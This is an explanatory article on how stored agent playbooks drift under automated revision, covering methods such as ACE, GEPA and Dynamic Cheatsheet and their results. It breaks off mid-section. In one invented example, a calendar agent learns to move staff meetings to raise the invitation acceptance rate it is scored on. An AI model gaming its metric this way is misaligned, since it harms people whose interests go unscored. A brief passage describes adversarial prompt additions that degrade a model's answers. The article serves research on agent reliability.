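# Evolving context playbooks for language models: how stored instructions drift and what controls them

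## Stored instructions that an agent revises from experience

A language-model agent is a language model connected to software that passes its output to tools, such as a calendar, a shop or a code interpreter, and returns their replies as further input. In research on these agents, a playbook is a persistent text of lessons and instructions that the agent reads before a task. After the task, the agent or a second model revises the playbook from experience. These revisions can change how the agent behaves over time without anyone retraining the model.

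A language model computes the probability of each possible next piece of text from its weights, the numbers set by training, and its context, the text it has been given as input. If the context includes the sentence "look up the invitee's time zone first", the model is more likely to do the lookup next, but it may still not do so, since models sometimes overlook or misapply what they read. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on revising prompts automatically, represents the adjustable part of a system as a pair, its prompts Π and its weights Θ. Revising a playbook changes Π without the retraining that would change Θ.

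An agent's stored instructions are usually easier to change than its weights, which its owner often cannot access. Reinforcement learning, the common way of training weights on success and failure, typically needs tens of thousands of attempts to fit a new task, according to Agrawal and colleagues. On six tasks, their prompt-revising method beat GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, by 6% on average with up to 35 times fewer attempts. They ran that comparison on Qwen3 8B, a small open model, so the result may not hold for large ones. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering* (the ACE paper, after its system), add that people can read stored instructions, new knowledge can be added to them immediately, and several models can share them.

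A playbook makes the input longer, because the model has to process it again at every call. Caching makes this much less expensive. In a test with GPT-5.1, the ACE researchers found that stored computation was reused for 91.8% of input tokens (words or parts of words), which cut the bill for input by 82.6%. Stored text also does not make up for ability the model lacks, which is a harder limit to overcome. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) found only limited gains for small models such as GPT-4o-mini, which solved so few of the hard problems that their memory filled with flawed and incomplete strategies.

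A model typically retains nothing between sessions, so, as Suzgun and colleagues point out, it often derives the same insight again or repeats the same error. Software can get around this by saving a text and pasting it into the next session's input. The text carries over the model's conclusions but not the evidence for them, unless someone has kept the raw episodes, meaning the attempts as they happened. In the next session, the model therefore reads its earlier guess as an instruction, in the same input as the instructions the owner wrote.

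### One turn of the loop

In an invented example, a calendar agent with an empty playbook works for a manager in London. The manager asks it to book half an hour with Priya on Thursday afternoon. The agent finds 15:00 free in the manager's calendar and sends an invitation. Priya declines because she works in Singapore, where that is late at night.

A reflection step now receives the trajectory, which records the agent's reasoning, its actions and their results, along with the feedback signal, here the single word "declined". Its diagnosis is that the agent chose the slot by London time and never looked up where the invitee works. An editing step turns the diagnosis into an entry, a separately stored lesson: "Before proposing a time to someone outside London, look up their time zone in the staff directory and stay within their working hours." A week later the manager wants a meeting with Tomás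 in Chicago. The model retains nothing of the exchange with Priya, but the entry is in its input. The agent checks the directory and offers 15:00 London time, which is 09:00 in Chicago, and Tomás accepts.

The word "declined" is equally consistent with other lessons, such as "Offer mornings only". That lesson would even have worked the next time with Priya, because a London morning is late afternoon for her, but it would have put Tomás's meeting in the middle of the night.

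Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Context Learning*, put the whole cycle into one line:

C(t+1) = f( C(t), g( τ(t), r(t), C(t) ) )

- C(t) is the context at step t, in this case the playbook as it stands before the task. (Their C also takes in tool definitions and anything else the agent can consult.)
- τ(t) is the trajectory. The agent A produces it from the task x(t) and the current playbook: τ(t) = A(x(t), C(t)).
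- r(t) is the outcome, which a scoring function R assigns to the trajectory, with the help of a correct answer where one exists. It can be a pass or fail, a number or a detailed test log.
- g is the reflection step. Its output is a diagnosis in ordinary language of what went wrong, why, and which part of the playbook to revise.
- f is the editing step, which applies the diagnosis to C(t) and yields the next playbook, C(t+1).

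In ACE, the Generator attempts the task, the Reflector implements g, and the Curator implements f. One model can fill all three roles, with a different prompt for each.

Vassilyev and colleagues compare the formula in detail to the training of weights. The trajectory corresponds to the model's prediction, the diagnosis to the gradient (the computed direction in which to adjust the weights), and the edit to the adjustment. They call the likeness functional rather than formal, since a diagnosis in words can be wrong, vague or self-contradictory in ways that a gradient cannot. They also report that the bare loop has familiar training problems. The playbook swings back and forth when the system rewrites it after one unusual failure, and a fix for a new special case can overwrite a strategy that already worked. Reflecting on a batch of attempts at once, a technique borrowed from ordinary training,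 dampens the swings.

Two features of the formula matter for what can go wrong later. First, the old playbook enters three times, in f, in g and inside τ(t), because the agent was following the playbook when it produced the trajectory. An entry therefore helps shape the evidence the system later uses to judge it. Second, no term compares the new playbook with the old one. A system has to add that comparison, as GEPA does when it discards a revised prompt that fails to raise the score on a small batch of tasks. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026; the randomized-curation study) divides the same cycle into growing a playbook, judging its lessons and serving some or all of them in the prompt. By its criterion, a playbook helps only if mean success with it exceeds mean success with none.

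### Offline and online adaptation

In offline adaptation, the agent writes its playbook from a set of training tasks. The developers then freeze the playbook and test it on held-out tasks. In online adaptation, the agent answers each live task with the current playbook, then updates the playbook from that task before moving on to the next. The ACE paper uses both protocols. In the online protocol, its researchers run every method through the same shuffled sequence of test tasks and score each answer before the update that follows it, so what the agent learns from a task can't raise its score on that task.

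The choice between offline and online revision affects what an experiment can show. An offline playbook is finished before use, so developers can read it, compare it with rivals and discard it, and the training tasks often come with correct answers. Live users rarely provide correct answers, so an online agent has to learn from error messages, users' reactions or its own assessment of its work. An online score is also an average over many versions of the playbook, each used for a single task, and a good average can conceal a poor final text. A wrong entry added early affects all later tasks, including the trajectories from which the agent learns next. Freezing a playbook stops its growth, but the text still depends on the order of the training tasks because it was built one batch after another.

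Some experiments lie between these protocols. The ACE researchers also test a warm-up, filling the playbook through offline training before online updating begins. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026; "the consolidation study") compares a memory that a model writes in one pass over all trajectories with one that it updates batch by batch, to imitate an agent in continual use. Pham and colleagues study only playbooks that stay fixed once built, so their results bear on live updating only indirectly.

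### Lineage and test environments

In March 2023, *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had an agent write a reflection after a failed attempt and read it before retrying the same task. The memory was usually limited to one to three reflections, and with it the agent completed 130 of 134 text-based household tasks. In August 2023, *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) carried lessons from one task to another. Its agent collected successes and failures on training tasks, built a list of insights by adding, editing and voting on them, and then had a single try at each new task. Dynamic Cheatsheet, in April 2025, updated the memory during live use, without correct answers, and had the model revise all of it as it went. GEPA, in July 2025, kept a pool of competing prompts that a model revises from the records of their runs. ACE was released in October 2025 and appeared at the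 machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It keeps lessons as separate entries and edits them locally, partly because its developers had seen a model ruin a long memory by rewriting all of it.

Most of the evidence on playbooks comes from a handful of test environments.

- **AppWorld** simulates nine everyday apps, among them Gmail and Venmo, which an agent operates by writing code; it has 457 programming interfaces and 750 tasks, by the count in *Position* (2026), a paper on agents that evolve. Trivedi, Khot and Hartmann (2024), in *AppWorld*, describe automatic tests that check the final state of the apps and also look for collateral damage.
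- **ALFWorld** is a household in text form, where the agent has to find, move, clean or chill objects.
- **WebShop** is a simulated online shop; in the task that *WebShop* (2022) sets, the agent must buy a product that matches a written request.
- **ScienceWorld**, from Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *ScienceWorld*, is a text environment for experiments at the level of elementary-school science, such as finding out whether an unknown material conducts electricity.
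- **ARC-AGI Stream**, which the consolidation study introduced, feeds the agent abstract puzzles from known families, with correct solutions available, and logs each decision to retain, delete or condense a memory.
- **FiNER**, from Loukas, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2022), in *FiNER*, asks for the right label, out of 139 types, on figures in company filings.
- **Formula** sets questions on similar financial data that require the model to apply a financial concept and calculate the answer.

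### Three kinds of drift

Drift occurs when successive updates change the stored text in ways that move the agent's behaviour away from what the evidence or the owner's instructions support. The term covers three different faults, and the calendar agent's one entry can illustrate all of them.

Repeated updates can strip detail from a stored instruction. For example, an entry that mentioned the staff directory and working hours can shrink to "Check time zones". The shorter version is still accurate, but it gives the agent less information. The ACE paper reports an extreme case in which a Dynamic Cheatsheet memory on AppWorld shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122 in a single update.

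A lesson can also become distorted. Suppose the entry becomes "Never offer afternoon slots to colleagues abroad". This is as specific as the original and fits what happened with Priya, but it is wrong for Tomás. In their consolidation study, Zhang and colleagues found this kind of distortion in ALFWorld, where repeated condensing removed the conditions under which lessons held. Advice then spread between two similar kinds of task, placing an object and cleaning it before placing it, and misled the agent. They distinguish this from ordinary forgetting because the model ends up with confident but incorrect procedures even when the set of tasks has not changed.

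Behaviour can also change in a respect that nobody is scoring. Suppose the developers judge the calendar agent by the share of invitations that people accept, and it acquires the entry "If no slot suits everyone, move one of the manager's one-to-one meetings to make room." Acceptances go up, and the entry is detailed and correct about how to get invitations accepted, but the manager's staff keep losing their meetings. In the formula, R counts only acceptances, so r(t) does not reflect the damage. A benchmark that reports only success would also miss it, though AppWorld's checks for collateral damage cover part of the problem. The consolidation study measures task success, so its evidence concerns lost detail and distorted lessons.

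One of these faults can cause another. If an update drops the words "ask the manager first" from an entry about moving meetings, the lost detail causes an unscored change in behaviour. Each fault still needs a different check. Earlier versions of the text show which details are missing, tests on neighbouring tasks show whether a lesson is being applied too widely, and an unscored change shows up only when someone measures the behaviour that changed.

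People can find some problems by reading the playbook, but not all of them. Advocates of the method count legibility among its main advantages, and the ACE paper notes that an expert who finds outdated or incorrect information can remove it, which is far harder to do with weights. But readers can't see a detail that is no longer there. They also can't tell a distorted lesson from a sound general rule by its wording, because whether its scope is right depends on the tasks. Nor can they identify unscored changes from an entry, which contains an instruction but not the consequences of following it.

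Pham and colleagues describe a faulty rule that most readers would probably accept. Every task in AppWorld ends with a call named complete_task, and a playbook that ACE had built from pass-or-fail feedback told the agent to "always pass a concrete, non-empty string literal as the answer argument". Many AppWorld tasks, however, expect no answer. With rules of this kind in the prompt, the model, Qwen3.8-27B, gave an answer on 69.0% of those tasks, against 37.5% without them. The Reflector had tagged the rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. The rule collected a tag in every episode because every episode ends with that call, and the Reflector never saw the same episode without the rule for comparison. When the researchers let the Reflector see the result of each unit test instead of only a pass or fail, it wrote no such rule.

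## Rewriting the whole text at each update

The simplest way to update the stored text is to give a model the old version and have it write a complete replacement. This lets the model reorganise everything at once, merging lessons that overlap and dropping those made obsolete by a better method. But the model must also reproduce every lesson worth keeping, including the many that had nothing to do with the latest task. Dynamic Cheatsheet and GEPA both rewrite the whole text, but only GEPA tests a new text before relying on it.

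### Dynamic Cheatsheet's cumulative mode

Suzgun and colleagues define the cumulative mode of Dynamic Cheatsheet with two equations, where i is the number of the task:

ỹ(i) = Gen( x(i), M(i) )

M(i+1) = Cur( M(i), x(i), ỹ(i) )

1. The generator, Gen, is a language model. It reads the new question x(i) and the current memory M(i), and writes an answer ỹ(i).
2. The curator, Cur, reads the old memory, the question and the answer. In the experiments it is the same model with a different prompt. Nobody gives it the correct answer, so it has to judge for itself whether the solution is right and worth keeping.
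3. The curator writes a full replacement, M(i+1). Its instructions are to add what will be useful again, to correct or remove entries that proved wrong, and to keep the whole text compact.
4. The generator reads M(i+1) with the next question.

The curator receives only the latest attempt, so earlier attempts can influence it only through what previous rewrites kept. A second mode, retrieval and synthesis, also stores past questions and answers. Before the generator answers, the software finds the three most similar past questions, and the curator revises the memory using those questions and the model's answers to them.

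The paper appeared at the conference EACL in March 2026. In its first version, from April 2025, the largest gains are on tasks that a single stored method can solve, such as Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o solved 10% of the puzzles with a plain prompt, 93% in the cumulative mode and 99% with retrieval. Early in the sequence, it wrote a Python program that tries every combination, then reused it for later puzzles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic without a program and improved only from 12% to 14%.

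On 30 problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, Sonnet's score rose from 23.3% to 50.0% in the cumulative mode. Part of this gain came from the prompt, which also includes instructions for planning a solution and for writing and running code. With the same prompt and an empty memory, Sonnet scored 36.7%, so the memory added 13.3 points, or four problems. On a larger set of 133 AIME problems, the score was 6.7% with a plain prompt, 30.1% with an empty memory and 38.4% in the cumulative mode.

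The memory sometimes lowered scores. On a set of engineering questions, GPT-4o fell from 53.2% to 44.0%. With the same prompt and an empty memory it scored 51.6%, so most of the drop appeared only when the memory had content.

### Context collapse

Models are generally better at reading long texts than at writing them, which is a problem for a method that requires a full copy at every update. Suzgun and colleagues saw curators write a note such as "Previous content [...] preserved" instead of copying the text. Software that saves the curator's output as the new memory would keep the note and lose the content. The next curator could not restore it, because M(i+1) is its only record of the past.

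In the ACE paper, Zhang and colleagues also report that the agent's accuracy fell when its AppWorld memory shrank. At step 60, the memory held 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7. At the next step, the memory held 122 tokens and accuracy was 57.1, lower than the 63.7 the same agent scored without adaptation. They use the term "context collapse" for the sudden shrinking of a long stored text when a model has to rewrite all of it. They attribute it to the model's tendency to compress the text into a short summary once it has grown large.

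The update removed more than 99% of the text, leaving 122 tokens, and the agent then scored 6.6 points below its accuracy with no memory, which was about 63.7. Losing the memory should only have returned accuracy to that level. The remaining text may have misled the agent, or the extra drop may be chance, and one pair of measurements isn't enough to tell which.

This case study covers one method and does not show how often such collapses occur. The ACE researchers argue that every method in which a model rewrites the whole context carries the same risk. That is plausible, since the model must copy out whatever is to be kept, but the risk probably varies with the length of the text. In Game of 24, Suzgun and colleagues compared consecutive versions of GPT-4o's memory word by word and found that it changed little after the first few updates. That memory was built around one program, which is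 much easier to copy than 18,000 tokens of advice on apps.

A collapse may also be hard to notice in an overall score. In the ACE paper's main results, Dynamic Cheatsheet scores 65.5 on AppWorld's normal test tasks, slightly above the 63.7 for the agent without memory. That average could include a collapse partway through the run.

Some 2026 papers use "context collapse" in a different sense. In *RaMem* (Yang, Kan and colleagues, 2026), it means that an agent retrieves a related memory from the wrong situation because the memory has lost the details that show when it applies.

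### GEPA's competing prompts

GEPA also has a model write complete new prompts, but it keeps the old ones and compares their scores with those of the new ones. Agrawal and colleagues start with tasks that software can score and split them into a feedback set, from which the model learns, and a validation set, on which GEPA compares prompts. Each round has five steps.

1. GEPA selects a prompt from its pool, which at first contains only the developers' starting prompt.
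2. It runs that prompt on three tasks from the feedback set. It records the model's reasoning and actions, the scores, and any text that the scoring produced, such as an error message from a compiler.
3. A model reads the prompt and these records, works out which instructions led to success or failure, and writes a new version.
4. GEPA runs the new version on the same three tasks and discards it unless its average score is higher.
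5. If the new version passes, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on every validation task.

When the budget of attempts runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation set. If a system uses several prompts, such as one for writing search queries and another for summarising the search results, each rewrite changes only one of them.

The choice in step 1 affects the result a great deal. If GEPA always revised the prompt with the best average, it could spend its whole budget refining one idea. It therefore chooses from a Pareto frontier, which here means the prompts that score best on at least one validation task. In this invented example, three prompts for a calendar agent compete on two tasks:

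| Prompt | Invite a colleague abroad | Move a weekly meeting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.55 |

Prompt A scores highest on the first task and prompt B on the second, so both are on the frontier. Prompt C is not, because B scores higher on both tasks. A search that always revised the prompt with the best average score would revise only B and never build on whatever makes A good at time zones. GEPA selects A or B with equal probability, since each leads on one task. A prompt that led on more tasks would be more likely to be selected.

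This frontier is narrower than the standard one, which keeps every option that no other option beats on every task. If C scored 0.7 on both tasks, the standard rule would keep it, because A is worse on the second task and B is worse on the first. GEPA would not build on C, because C doesn't have the top score on either task, but it could still return C at the end, because C would have the best average.

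Agrawal and colleagues tested the selection rule on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B. Choosing from the frontier raised the average score by 12.44 points over the starting prompts. Always revising the best prompt raised it by 6.05, and keeping a pool of the top four raised it by 5.11.

The main comparison covers six benchmarks in question answering, mathematics, instruction following, fact checking and privacy. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average score from 53.03 to 65.22, while MIPROv2, an established optimiser that tunes instructions and worked examples together, reached 58.67. With Qwen3 8B, GEPA raised the average from 45.23 to 54.85, and MIPROv2 reached 47.84. The gains were uneven. GPT-4.1 Mini rose from 38 to 69 on HotpotQA, where a question requires facts from several documents, but Qwen3 8B gained less than two points on the instruction-following benchmark IFBench. On AIME 2025,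 reinforcement learning scored 38 and GEPA scored 32.

### How a validation score stops a collapsed text

Suppose GEPA rewrote a long prompt down to 122 tokens. It would run the short version on three tasks and discard it unless it did better than the long one. In Dynamic Cheatsheet's cumulative mode, the short version would become the memory without such a test, because the curator's equation contains no score. Without correct answers, the software could not easily calculate one.

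Three tasks alone are a weak test. If we assume that all attempts are independent, a text with the lower accuracy from the AppWorld case (57.1%) will beat one with the higher accuracy (66.7%) in about a quarter of three-task comparisons. On a full validation set of 300 tasks, the number Agrawal and colleagues use for three of their benchmarks, the worse text would come out ahead less than 1% of the time. The long prompt would also still be in the pool, so GEPA could return it or build on it later.

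This protection takes a lot of computation. Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA uses most of its attempts for validation. In the ACE researchers' breakdown for AppWorld, validating prompts took 139 million of GEPA's 204 million input tokens. The method also needs tasks with a reliable score, so it suits offline adaptation better than live use.

A prompt can also pass validation and still do worse on new tasks. GEPA's Merge variant combines prompts from separate lines of revision. With Qwen3 8B on IFBench, it produced a system that scored 28.23 on the test, while the starting prompts scored 36.90. GEPA returns the candidate with the best average validation score from a pool that includes the starting prompts, so the merged system must have scored at least as well as they did in validation. But the test used kinds of instructions that were absent from the training and validation tasks.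 Validation can therefore reject a collapsed text only if the lost lessons affect performance on the validation tasks.

### Brevity bias

A prompt can lack detail even if it never collapsed. The ACE researchers call the tendency of prompt optimisation to produce short, generic instructions brevity bias. They argue that such instructions leave out advice on tools, rules of thumb for the field and warnings about common mistakes.

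Their evidence comes from *The Prompt Alchemist* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which studied prompts for generating unit tests, small programs that check whether other code works. The study tried several existing optimisers on Java software, including OPRO, which has a model read earlier prompts and write a different one that should score higher. OPRO kept producing variations on one sentence. All four examples in the paper begin with "Create unit tests to", followed by a phrase about checking that the methods work. Tests written with an optimised prompt also repeated errors from the starting prompt, such as failing to handle an exception. Other tests failed because they tried to create objects directly from an abstract class, which Java does not allow. To avoid that, the model needed information about which usable subclasses the project contained.

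These findings only partly support the ACE researchers' claim. The OPRO prompts are generic and nearly identical, but all about the same length, so they are evidence of repetition more than of shrinking. OPRO also gives the model no account of what went wrong, whereas GEPA's model reads the failures before it revises the prompt. The missing subclasses are a separate problem, because they differ from class to class and no fixed prompt could list them for every project. Gao and colleagues solved it by having their system, MAPS, search the project's code. MAPS also turns common failures into rules for the prompt and pushes the optimiser towards more varied wording. Its tests covered an average of 6.19% more lines of code than those of rival methods, but that gain comes from all three changes together.

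Agrawal and colleagues count short prompts as a strength because they cost less to run and get faster responses. GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's and scored higher. But MIPROv2's prompts are long mainly because they contain worked examples, while GEPA's consist mostly of instructions, often detailed ones. The revising model in GEPA is even instructed to include all niche and domain-specific facts, since the agent may not have access to them later. In one case, a one-line starting prompt for writing search queries grew into a page of advice on finding documents that the first search had missed. That page is short compared with a set of worked examples, but much longer than any prompt OPRO produced.

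The ACE paper argues that models can pick out what is relevant by themselves, so it prefers long playbooks. It acknowledges that HotPotQA often benefits more from concise, high-level instructions and that Game of 24 may need only one reusable rule, which fits GPT-4o's success with a single stored program. On AppWorld, ACE's long playbook raised the average input per task from about 172,000 tokens to 366,000, before any savings from caching. The average with GEPA's prompt was about 169,000.

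Extra text can also make answers worse. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to search for additions that would lower a model's score without contradicting the task. One prompt it found, with stray facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, cut GPT-5 Mini's success on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%. In most cases the model copied the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in. Since they had searched for a harmful prompt, ordinary irrelevant text probably does much less damage. Suzgun and colleagues tested more natural clutter by giving GPT-4o all its earlier questions and answers, unedited. It scored 13.3% on AIME 2024, against 20.0% with a plain prompt, a difference of only two problems.

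The right length therefore depends on how much the model needs to be told. An agent in AppWorld needs many specific entries on how each app's interface behaves, while an agent solving a puzzle with one winning method needs only that method.

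## Adding and editing separate entries

Zhang and colleagues designed ACE so that a model writes only the new entries and ordinary software inserts them. The existing entries keep their exact wording no matter how long the playbook grows.

### The ACE algorithm

Each entry has an identifier, a short text such as a strategy, a code snippet or a warning, and two counters. The counters record how often the Reflector has tagged the entry as helpful and how often as harmful. An update has up to six steps.

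1. The Generator attempts the task with the playbook in its prompt. On FiNER, it also lists the identifiers of the entries it found relevant.
2. The Reflector reads the attempt, the feedback signal and those entries. It states what went wrong, why, what the Generator should have done and which principle to remember, and it tags each entry as helpful, harmful or neutral. It can refine its lessons over several rounds, up to five in the main experiments.
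3. The Curator compares the lessons with the playbook and writes a small set of changes, called a delta. Its instructions are to add only what is missing, and it can return an empty list.
4. Ordinary code merges the delta into the playbook. It gives each new entry an identifier, appends it to the right section and updates the counters.
5. A clean-up step looks for near-duplicates by comparing the entries' embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when two texts have similar meanings. It can run after every update or only when the playbook no longer fits in the model's input.
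6. Once the playbook reaches a set length, a pruning step merges or removes older and less useful entries.

In offline adaptation, ACE can repeat this for several epochs, or passes over the training tasks. The main experiments allow up to five.

On AppWorld, the Generator's prompt has no instruction to list identifiers. The Reflector instead receives the whole playbook and has to infer from the trajectory which entries affected the outcome.

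### One update on a three-entry playbook

In this invented example, the London manager's calendar agent starts with three entries:

```
STRATEGIES & INSIGHTS
[str-00001] helpful=4 harmful=0 :: Before proposing a time to someone
    outside London, look up their time zone in the staff directory and
    stay within their working hours.
[str-00002] helpful=6 harmful=1 :: Offer the earliest slot that is free
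    in the manager's calendar.
```

COMMON MISTAKES TO AVOID
[mis-00003] helpful=2 harmful=0 :: Do not book over events marked
    "private".
```

The manager asks for half an hour on Friday with Omar, who works in Dubai. The agent looks up his time zone and offers 09:00 in London, which is 13:00 for him. Omar declines because he has a team meeting then. The agent reports that it used the first two entries.

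The Reflector concludes that the agent checked only one of the two calendars. It tags the first entry as helpful, because the time was within Omar's working hours, and the second as harmful. The Curator finds nothing in the playbook about invitees' calendars and writes one addition. After the merge, the playbook reads:

```
STRATEGIES & INSIGHTS
[str-00001] helpful=5 harmful=0 :: Before proposing a time to someone
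    outside London, look up their time zone in the staff directory and
    stay within their working hours.
[str-00002] helpful=6 harmful=2 :: Offer the earliest slot that is free
    in the manager's calendar.
[str-00004] helpful=0 harmful=0 :: Before offering a slot, check that it
    is also free in the invitee's shared calendar.

COMMON MISTAKES TO AVOID
[mis-00003] helpful=2 harmful=0 :: Do not book over events marked
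    "private".
```

Two counters have changed and one entry is new, but the wording of the old entries is the same. The second is now misleading because, read literally, it conflicts with the new entry whenever the invitee isn't free during the manager's first free slot. The agent then has to decide which entry to follow.

Suppose the Curator later adds "Look at the invitee's calendar before suggesting a time". The clean-up step would probably match this with the fourth entry and merge the two. The step is less suited to finding the conflict with the second entry, because embeddings measure how similar two texts are, and similar instructions can still contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues mention contradiction detection as a possible extension.

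### What the released software does

The published software does less than the full algorithm. *ACE*, a review written for the Commonplace knowledge base, examined one version of the code and found that the Curator can only add entries. The code recognises requests to update, merge or delete entries, but the functions for carrying them out are unfinished. The Curator prompts printed in the ACE paper for FiNER and AppWorld also offer only an "ADD" operation. The review covers the finance code, and Zhang and colleagues released the AppWorld code separately, so the two could differ in other ways.

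In a copy of the project's instructions, Zhang and colleagues list the merging of near-duplicate entries as off by default, with a similarity threshold of 0.9 if it is turned on. The defaults also include one epoch, three rounds of reflection and a playbook budget of 80,000 tokens. According to the *ACE* review, the software shows this budget to the Curator but doesn't enforce it. Under the default settings, then, the software never deletes an entry or changes its wording.

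The counters don't remove anything either. The software uses them to count how many entries are performing well, causing problems or going unused, and includes these statistics in the Curator's prompt. But if the Curator can only add entries, the most it can do about a problematic one is add a correction. The Generator can see the counters too, since they are part of the playbook's text, and may give less weight to an entry with many harmful tags.

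The review also found that entries don't show which task or reflection they came from, so anyone who doubts an entry has to search the logs. When a run starts from an existing playbook, numbering restarts at 1, so a new entry can receive an identifier already in use. The Reflector's tags for that identifier would then refer to more than one lesson.

The released code includes a safeguard that doesn't depend on separate entries. In offline adaptation, the software scores the playbook on validation tasks every 100 steps by default and keeps the best-scoring version for the final test. This takes much less computation than GEPA's similar check on every new prompt. It could recover a good version of the playbook if a run went wrong late, but it can't show which entry caused the problem.

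### Which parts of ACE raise its score

Zhang and colleagues measured how much each part of ACE contributes by removing or varying parts and testing the resulting playbooks on AppWorld's test-normal set. The set has 168 tasks, grouped into 56 scenarios that each contain three variants of the same task. An agent completes a scenario only if it succeeds on all three variants. The first five rows below come from the tests that removed parts, and the last four come from a separate test that varied the number of reflection rounds.

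| Version | Tasks completed (%) | Scenarios completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base agent, no playbook | 63.7 | 42.9 |
| ACE without incremental updates | 67.3 | 46.4 |
| ACE without Reflector, one epoch | 70.8 | 55.4 |
| ACE with Reflector, one epoch | 72.0 | 60.7 |
| Full ACE | 76.2 | 64.3 |
| 1 reflection round | 69.0 | 53.6 |
| 3 reflection rounds | 74.4 | 57.1 |
| 5 reflection rounds | 72.6 | 62.5 |
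| 10 reflection rounds | 71.4 | 58.9 |

These scores have no error bars. With 168 tasks and a success rate of around 70%, chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 3.5 points. The standard error of the difference between two scores is about 5 points if the runs are independent. Using the same tasks in both runs makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but building a new playbook each time adds variation. The table shows how far results can move. Full ACE, which allows up to five rounds of reflection, scores 76.2, while the five-round version in the separate test scores 72.6. The ACE paper does not explain the gap.

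Incremental updates have the largest effect of any part of ACE. Without them, it completed 15 fewer of the 168 tasks (8.9 percentage points) and 10 fewer scenarios. The size of the drop fits the account of context collapse, but one run of each version isn't conclusive. If the five-round score of 72.6 is the better estimate of ACE's performance, the difference is only nine tasks.

The evidence for a separate Reflector is much weaker. Adding it to one-epoch ACE raised the test-normal score by 1.2 points, or two tasks, but lowered the score on the harder test-challenge set from 55.9 to 54.9. Both changes are well within the noise. Running several epochs instead of one gained seven more tasks on test-normal, which is suggestive at most. ACE without a Reflector or repeated epochs achieved 12.7 points of the full system's 17.0-point gain over the base agent, averaged over task and scenario completion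 on both test sets.

Zhang and colleagues recommend five rounds of reflection and warn that ten can lead to overthinking. But the scores for three, five and ten rounds differ by at most five tasks, which is too little to show that any of them is better. One round scored lowest on both measures, nine tasks behind three rounds, and may be too few.

Filling the playbook offline before online adaptation raised the same four-score average from 56.1 to 59.5. Most of the gain came from the test-challenge set, where task completion rose from 61.4 to 66.0.

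### How long a playbook needs to be

The ACE paper argues for long, detailed playbooks, but its tests on FiNER don't show a benefit from extra length. With the limit set at 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, accuracy was 78.6%, 78.4% and 78.3%, differences far too small to matter. If the playbooks reached the limits, the shortest did as well as one up to ten times longer. But if they stayed under 10,000 tokens, nothing was pruned, and the test doesn't show how pruning affects accuracy.

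Zhang and colleagues also varied how similar two entries had to be before ACE merged them. Accuracy was 77.0 with a threshold of 50%, 73.9 with 70% and 78.6 with 90%, compared with 70.7 for the base model. There is no obvious reason why the middle threshold should do worse than the other two, so the dip probably reflects variation between runs. If so, two runs of ACE on FiNER can differ by several points even with the same settings.

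Separate entries also make it possible to give the model only part of the playbook. In *Retrieval over ACE Playbooks*, Bethina, Hong and Zhang (2026) used embeddings to select the 20 pieces of a 174,000-token playbook most relevant to each FiNER question, about 2,500 tokens. Accuracy was 78.0% with these pieces, 80.1% with the whole playbook and 74.3% with no playbook. Less than 2% of the playbook therefore gave almost two-thirds of the accuracy gain.

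The same idea worked badly on AppWorld. There, a model searched the playbook by writing code and chose 50 entries for each task. With the best playbook, this lowered task completion by 7.7 points and scenario completion by 12.5. On the hardest tasks, completion fell from 52.4% to 33.3%. With a noisier playbook, built in one epoch, task completion rose by 1.8 points but scenario completion fell by 5.3.

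Bethina and colleagues conclude that a good playbook contains connected guidance, which selecting only the top entries can break up. Their selector also saw only the task instruction, so it could hardly predict which problem with an app would arise halfway through. Either explanation is a reason not to treat entries as independent just because the software can edit them separately, since deleting one may make another less useful.

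### What ACE costs

Offline adaptation on AppWorld took 9,517 seconds with ACE and 53,898 with GEPA, so ACE took 82.3% less time. ACE also used 39.3 million input tokens, compared with GEPA's 204.1 million, mainly because it wrote only the additions and didn't test each new version on a validation set. In online adaptation on FiNER, ACE took 5,503 seconds and cost $2.90, while Dynamic Cheatsheet took 65,104 seconds and cost $17.70.

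The token comparison favors ACE somewhat, because Zhang and colleagues ran it for one epoch with one round of reflection. If its token use grew in proportion to the number of epochs, five epochs would take about 196 million tokens, almost as many as GEPA. Bethina and colleagues say the ACE paper's best AppWorld playbook was produced in two epochs, which by the same estimate would take about 79 million tokens, not counting any extra rounds of reflection.

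The ACE paper also gives two very different counts of ACE's rollouts, a term that normally means complete attempts at a task. The main text reports 357 rollouts for ACE and 1,434 for GEPA, while the appendix reports 2,075 and 1,455. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the token counts suggest that the appendix uses the word in two senses. An ACE rollout there averages about 19,000 input tokens, and a GEPA rollout about 140,000. An attempt at an AppWorld task takes many model calls, and in the final tests it used at least 169,000 input tokens on average. GEPA's appendix figure therefore probably counts whole attempts, and ACE's probably counts single model calls. The 357 could be whole attempts over several epochs, since there were 90 training tasks, but the paper has no breakdown to confirm this. Running time and total tokens are safer measures for comparing the two methods.

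Using the finished playbook is more expensive. ACE's agent processes about twice as many input tokens per AppWorld task as GEPA's, although caching makes most of them much cheaper. Selecting different entries for each task would shorten the input, but less of it could be cached, because caching relies on the same text recurring across calls.

### Evolving the updating procedure

ACE always updates the playbook in the same way, by reflecting on one attempt at a time and adding to a list. In *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (January 2026), Ye, He and colleagues have an agent revise the update procedure too. They call this procedure a skill, and it is a folder that can contain instructions, programs and templates for building a context. Context here means a playbook or any other material the model receives with a task.

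They describe the aim as one optimisation inside another:

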